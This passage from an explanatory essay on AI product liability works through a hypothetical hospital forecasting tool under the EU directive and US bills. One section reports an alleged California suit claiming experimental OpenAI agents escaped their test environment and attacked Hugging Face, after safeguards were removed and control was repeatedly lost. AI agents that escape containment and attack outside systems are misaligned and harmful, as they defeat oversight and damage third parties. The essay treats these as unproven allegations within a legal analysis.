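Causation is harder to prove than the defect. Suppose all 50 returning patients had serious infections, and follow-up visits would have prevented 10 of them. Nobody can tell which 10, so each patient has only a one-in-five chance of having been harmed by the defect. A court that required causation to be more likely than not would reject all 50 claims, while a court that presumed causation might accept all 50 unless the firm used the same statistics to rebut the presumption. Some legal systems compensate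 people for a lost chance of a better outcome, which could lead to partial payments instead.

### Three faults in the hospital tool

The next table applies the directive to three faults, assuming the patient has proved injury and causation. The last column lists the records that would distinguish each fault from the others.

| Fault | Software firm | AI company | What the records would show |
|---|---|---|---|
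| The model understates the risk for one group | Liable | Possibly liable | Raw forecasts are already too low for that group |
| The firm extremized the average of near-identical runs | Liable | Not liable | The averages match the return rates, but the displayed figures don't |
| The firm kept an old correction after a model update | Liable | Probably not liable | The displayed figures became wrong on the date of the update |

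Suppose the model's forecasts are 15 percentage points too low for patients whose notes came through an interpreter. A patient with a 30% risk sees a forecast of 15% and misses a visit. The software firm is liable because it built the model into its tool, even if it could not inspect the training data.

The AI company is liable too if the model was defective. A defect would be easier to show if the company had marketed the model for clinical forecasts. If it sold a general-purpose model, it could argue that the defect lay in the firm's decision to use the model without testing it on different groups of patients. The firm might reply that medical use was foreseeable. Patients would have no claim under this directive for bias that injured nobody, though they might have one under other laws.

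A developer that releases a free and open-source model outside any commercial activity is exempt from liability. Under the recitals, the integrator remains liable for defects in such software, so a firm that chooses a free model may be unable to share the cost.

In the second case (extremized copies), the firm's doubling caused the whole error. The AI company's product wasn't defective, and even if a court found some fault in it, the company could argue that the tool's design caused the error.

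The defence for undiscoverable defects depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so the firm can't rely on it just because it didn't know about the problem. Comparing the displayed figures with past outcomes would have revealed the problem. Some countries may not allow the defence at all, since member states can keep existing laws that exclude it and, for certain products, introduce new ones.

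Suppose the firm's correction turned the old model's 30% forecasts into 19%, the rate at which those patients came back. The AI company then releases a model whose 30% forecasts are accurate, but the tool still applies the old correction and displays 19%. That is just below the threshold, so these patients lose their visits.

Normally, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. The software firm could have updated its own correction, so it would probably be liable even if it never changed the tool after the sale.

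The AI company's position depends on whether it gave notice before replacing the old version, as well as on the new model's accuracy. A better-calibrated model is hardly defective in itself, but without notice the firm had no chance to test it. The patient could still recover damages from the firm, which would then have to rely on its contract or national law to recover anything from the AI company. An integrator would be wise to secure advance notice of each new version and continued access to the old one while it tests the replacement.

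An update can also affect which law applies. The 1985 rules cover a tool sold in 2025. But under the recitals, a product substantially modified through software counts as a new product, placed on the market on the day of the change. Switching to a very different model in 2027 could therefore bring the tool under the new directive and restart the ten-year period. A routine upgrade that the seller had planned for in its original risk assessment probably wouldn't.

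### Does a doctor's decision break the chain?

The tool only displays a figure, and a doctor decides whether to arrange a visit. Under the directive, if a defect contributed to the damage, someone else's act or omission doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. The patient could therefore recover in full from the software firm even if the doctor should have noticed the patient's symptoms, and the firm might then seek a share from the hospital. Only the injured person's own fault, or that of someone for whom they are responsible, can reduce the payment.

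The defect must still have caused the damage. The false 10% made no difference if the doctor never looked at it, or would have refused a visit even at 25% because every appointment was taken. The hospital's records could help establish whether the figure affected the decision, for instance by showing how often doctors arranged visits for patients just above and just below the threshold.

The doctor's liability depends on national law and on what a competent doctor would have done. A doctor who sees only "10%" can't know that the average was 25%, so relying on the figure may have been reasonable. The case against the doctor is stronger if the patient had an obvious fever. Finding the doctor liable or not liable would not by itself release the software firm.

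VentureBeat reports that a US Senate bill, the RISE Act of 2025, would instead let developers obtain protection from lawsuits by publishing details of their training data, evaluations and known failures, along with the instructions that shape the model's behaviour. They would have to update these documents within 30 days of a version change or a newly discovered flaw, and reckless developers would lose the protection. Doctors would keep their existing duties to patients. According to the copy of the bill on congress.wiki, the protection covers errors that arise when a "learned professional" uses an AI product, but not fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

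This would encourage developers to disclose far more than most do now. But if the developer has published everything the law requires and the doctor has reasonably relied on a wrong figure, the patient may be unable to recover damages from either. A developer could also accurately document an outdated correction without fixing it, and might keep its protection unless a court found that reckless.

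### California sues over a whole arrangement

In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a series of security incidents (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The allegations, which are unproven, are unusual because they concern a decision to combine particular models with a particular test environment and level of oversight.

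The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The attack allegedly involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had deliberately left out or removed safeguards that it uses in public models, missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. OpenAI has also allegedly admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

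Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. On this theory, the alleged wrong was combining those models with that environment. A model without safeguards might be acceptable in a secure environment with constant monitoring, as might a weak environment with a harmless model. The court therefore doesn't have to decide whether the model or the software around it was the real cause.

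This theory is easier to apply to OpenAI than to the hospital tool, because one company trained the models, built the test environment and ran the monitoring. No single company made all of those choices for the hospital tool. The software firm comes closest, because it chose the model and wrote the scaffold, but the AI company can change the model and the hospital controls how its doctors use the result.

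The case also won't set a general rule for compensation, because it relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances and seeks court orders and civil penalties. The European directive wouldn't have compensated Hugging Face either, since only individuals can claim under it.

### Other American rules and bills

American courts generally decide product liability cases under state law, and they have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of the law, a component supplier is liable if the component itself is defective and causes harm. The supplier is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component and the integration made the finished product defective.

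An AI company that only rents out a model would therefore probably not be liable for the firm's extremizing, but it could be if its engineers had helped design the aggregation rule. The Restatement gives suppliers a reason to avoid helping with integration, even though their advice might make the product safer.

The AI LEAD Act, another Senate bill from 2025, would make AI systems a "covered product" in liability cases. The text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee includes AI integrated into other software and defines developers and deployers separately.

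The definition in the committee's summary is broad enough to cover the model, the hospital tool or both, since each is software that makes predictions. A court might therefore still have to decide which was defective.

Newer proposals focus on developers. In October 2026, Wu reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. In November, three members of the House, including one Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) emphasises safety frameworks, incident reporting, and civil penalties for violations.

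A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act followed. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and Congress has not passed it.

The clause fits the attack on Hugging Face well. It fits the hospital tool less well, because displaying a low percentage is not obviously an action against the patient. It could also be hard to apply when one company's scaffold causes another company's model to do harm. For example, if a planner divides a dangerous job into harmless-looking steps, the model carries out the action, but the integrator wrote the software that hid the danger.

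### Who should pay?

One approach is to assign liability to whoever can best prevent the harm. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, asks whether those better able to identify and reduce risks should bear more of the responsibility. For the hospital tool, who can best prevent the harm depends on the fault. The AI company can best correct a bias in its training, the software firm can best test the displayed figure, and the hospital can best notice that its patients differ from those in the tests.

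#### The integrator

The case for making the integrator liable is that it chooses the parts and can test how they work together. It can also compare the final figure with outcomes, even without access to the model's weights. Making the integrator liable would also give the patient an obvious company to sue, without having to trace the fault first.

Whether the law requires proof of carelessness matters most for the outdated correction. If it did, the AI company could argue that it released a better model, the firm could argue that its correction was right when fitted, and the hospital could argue that it followed the instructions. If a court accepted all three arguments, nobody would pay, even though the assembled tool was plainly wrong. Liability without fault avoids this outcome because the patient only has to prove that the tool was defective and caused the injury.

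One weakness of holding the integrator liable is that a small software firm may be unable to pay for hundreds of injuries, and a firm that expects to go bankrupt has less reason to prevent them. Compulsory insurance would help, especially if insurers charged less to firms that test the figures they display. The integrator also has little power over a large AI company that won't share its records or give notice of updates.

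#### The model provider

AI companies can often pay more in damages than integrators can, and one improvement to a model can protect the customers of many integrators. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI, has drafted a template state law that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Claimants wouldn't have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. Integrators and deployers would be exempt, and developers couldn't use contracts to pass the cost to them. A developer that released a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm.

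This gives developers a strong reason to consider what others might build with their models. The argument is much weaker for ordinary errors. If the AI company had to pay for the hospital tool's extremizing, the firm that chose the factor would have little financial reason to check it, and the AI company might not know the factor existed. The institute's bill avoids most of this problem by applying only to catastrophic harm and leaving negligence claims in place.

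#### Shared by layer

A second model law from the Future of Life Institute would treat the developer as the manufacturer of its model unless a third party altered it substantially and unforeseeably. Developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly liable, with each party's share based on its actual contribution to the harm. The law lists control mechanisms, security and testing before release among the factors that help a court decide whether a model is defective.

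Basing the shares on contribution is better than fixing them in advance. Suppose checking the correction would cost a firm €50,000 and prevent €400,000 of expected harm. A firm liable for all the harm would run the check, but a firm whose share was fixed at 10% would not, because the check would save it only €40,000. A court that looked at actual contributions could hold the firm liable for the full amount of harm caused by its own extremizing.

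Those contributions are hard to measure. In the case of the outdated correction, the old model was accurate with the correction and the new model was accurate without it, so there is no natural percentage for each part. Assigning duties to each layer beforehand would be more workable. For example, the AI company could be required to announce new versions, the integrator to retest its correction, and the hospital to report outcomes. A court could then ask which of them had failed in its duty.

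This should affect how the companies divide the cost, not whether the patient receives compensation. A patient who could collect from each company only its own share would have to prove how much each one contributed to the harm, and would lose money whenever one was insolvent. Joint liability moves both problems to the companies, which have better records and can negotiate in advance how to handle these problems.

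Keeping those records would also help the companies. *Catastrophic Liability*, a 2025 paper on managing the risks of advanced AI, argues that current opacity leaves everyone worse off. An integrator can defend its earlier work if it can show that the raw forecasts were accurate until an update, and an AI company can resist a claim for later harm if it can show what notice it gave.

#### A common fund

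A fund could pay injured patients without identifying the faulty part. Companies might contribute according to how many forecasts they sell. Under the directive, member states can already use compensation schemes, preferably ones not funded with public money, when nobody is liable or the liable companies can't pay.

A fund would help in the extremizing case if the software firm went bankrupt, because the AI company isn't liable and the patient couldn't claim from anyone else under the directive. But a fund that charged every company the same rate would make careful firms pay for careless ones, and it might settle claims without anyone finding the error. The fund would preserve some of the pressure to improve if it charged more to companies with poor results and required them to disclose their records before it paid.

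Several US senators argued for both civil and criminal liability, saying it would give companies more incentive to prevent harm, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. That argument favours a fund as a backstop to lawsuits, not a replacement. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025), on liability for AI agents, also recommends investigating how to combine different approaches. For a tool like the hospital's, a sensible combination would let the patient claim first from the integrator, keep the AI company jointly liable when its model is defective, and use a fund only when the liable companies can't pay.
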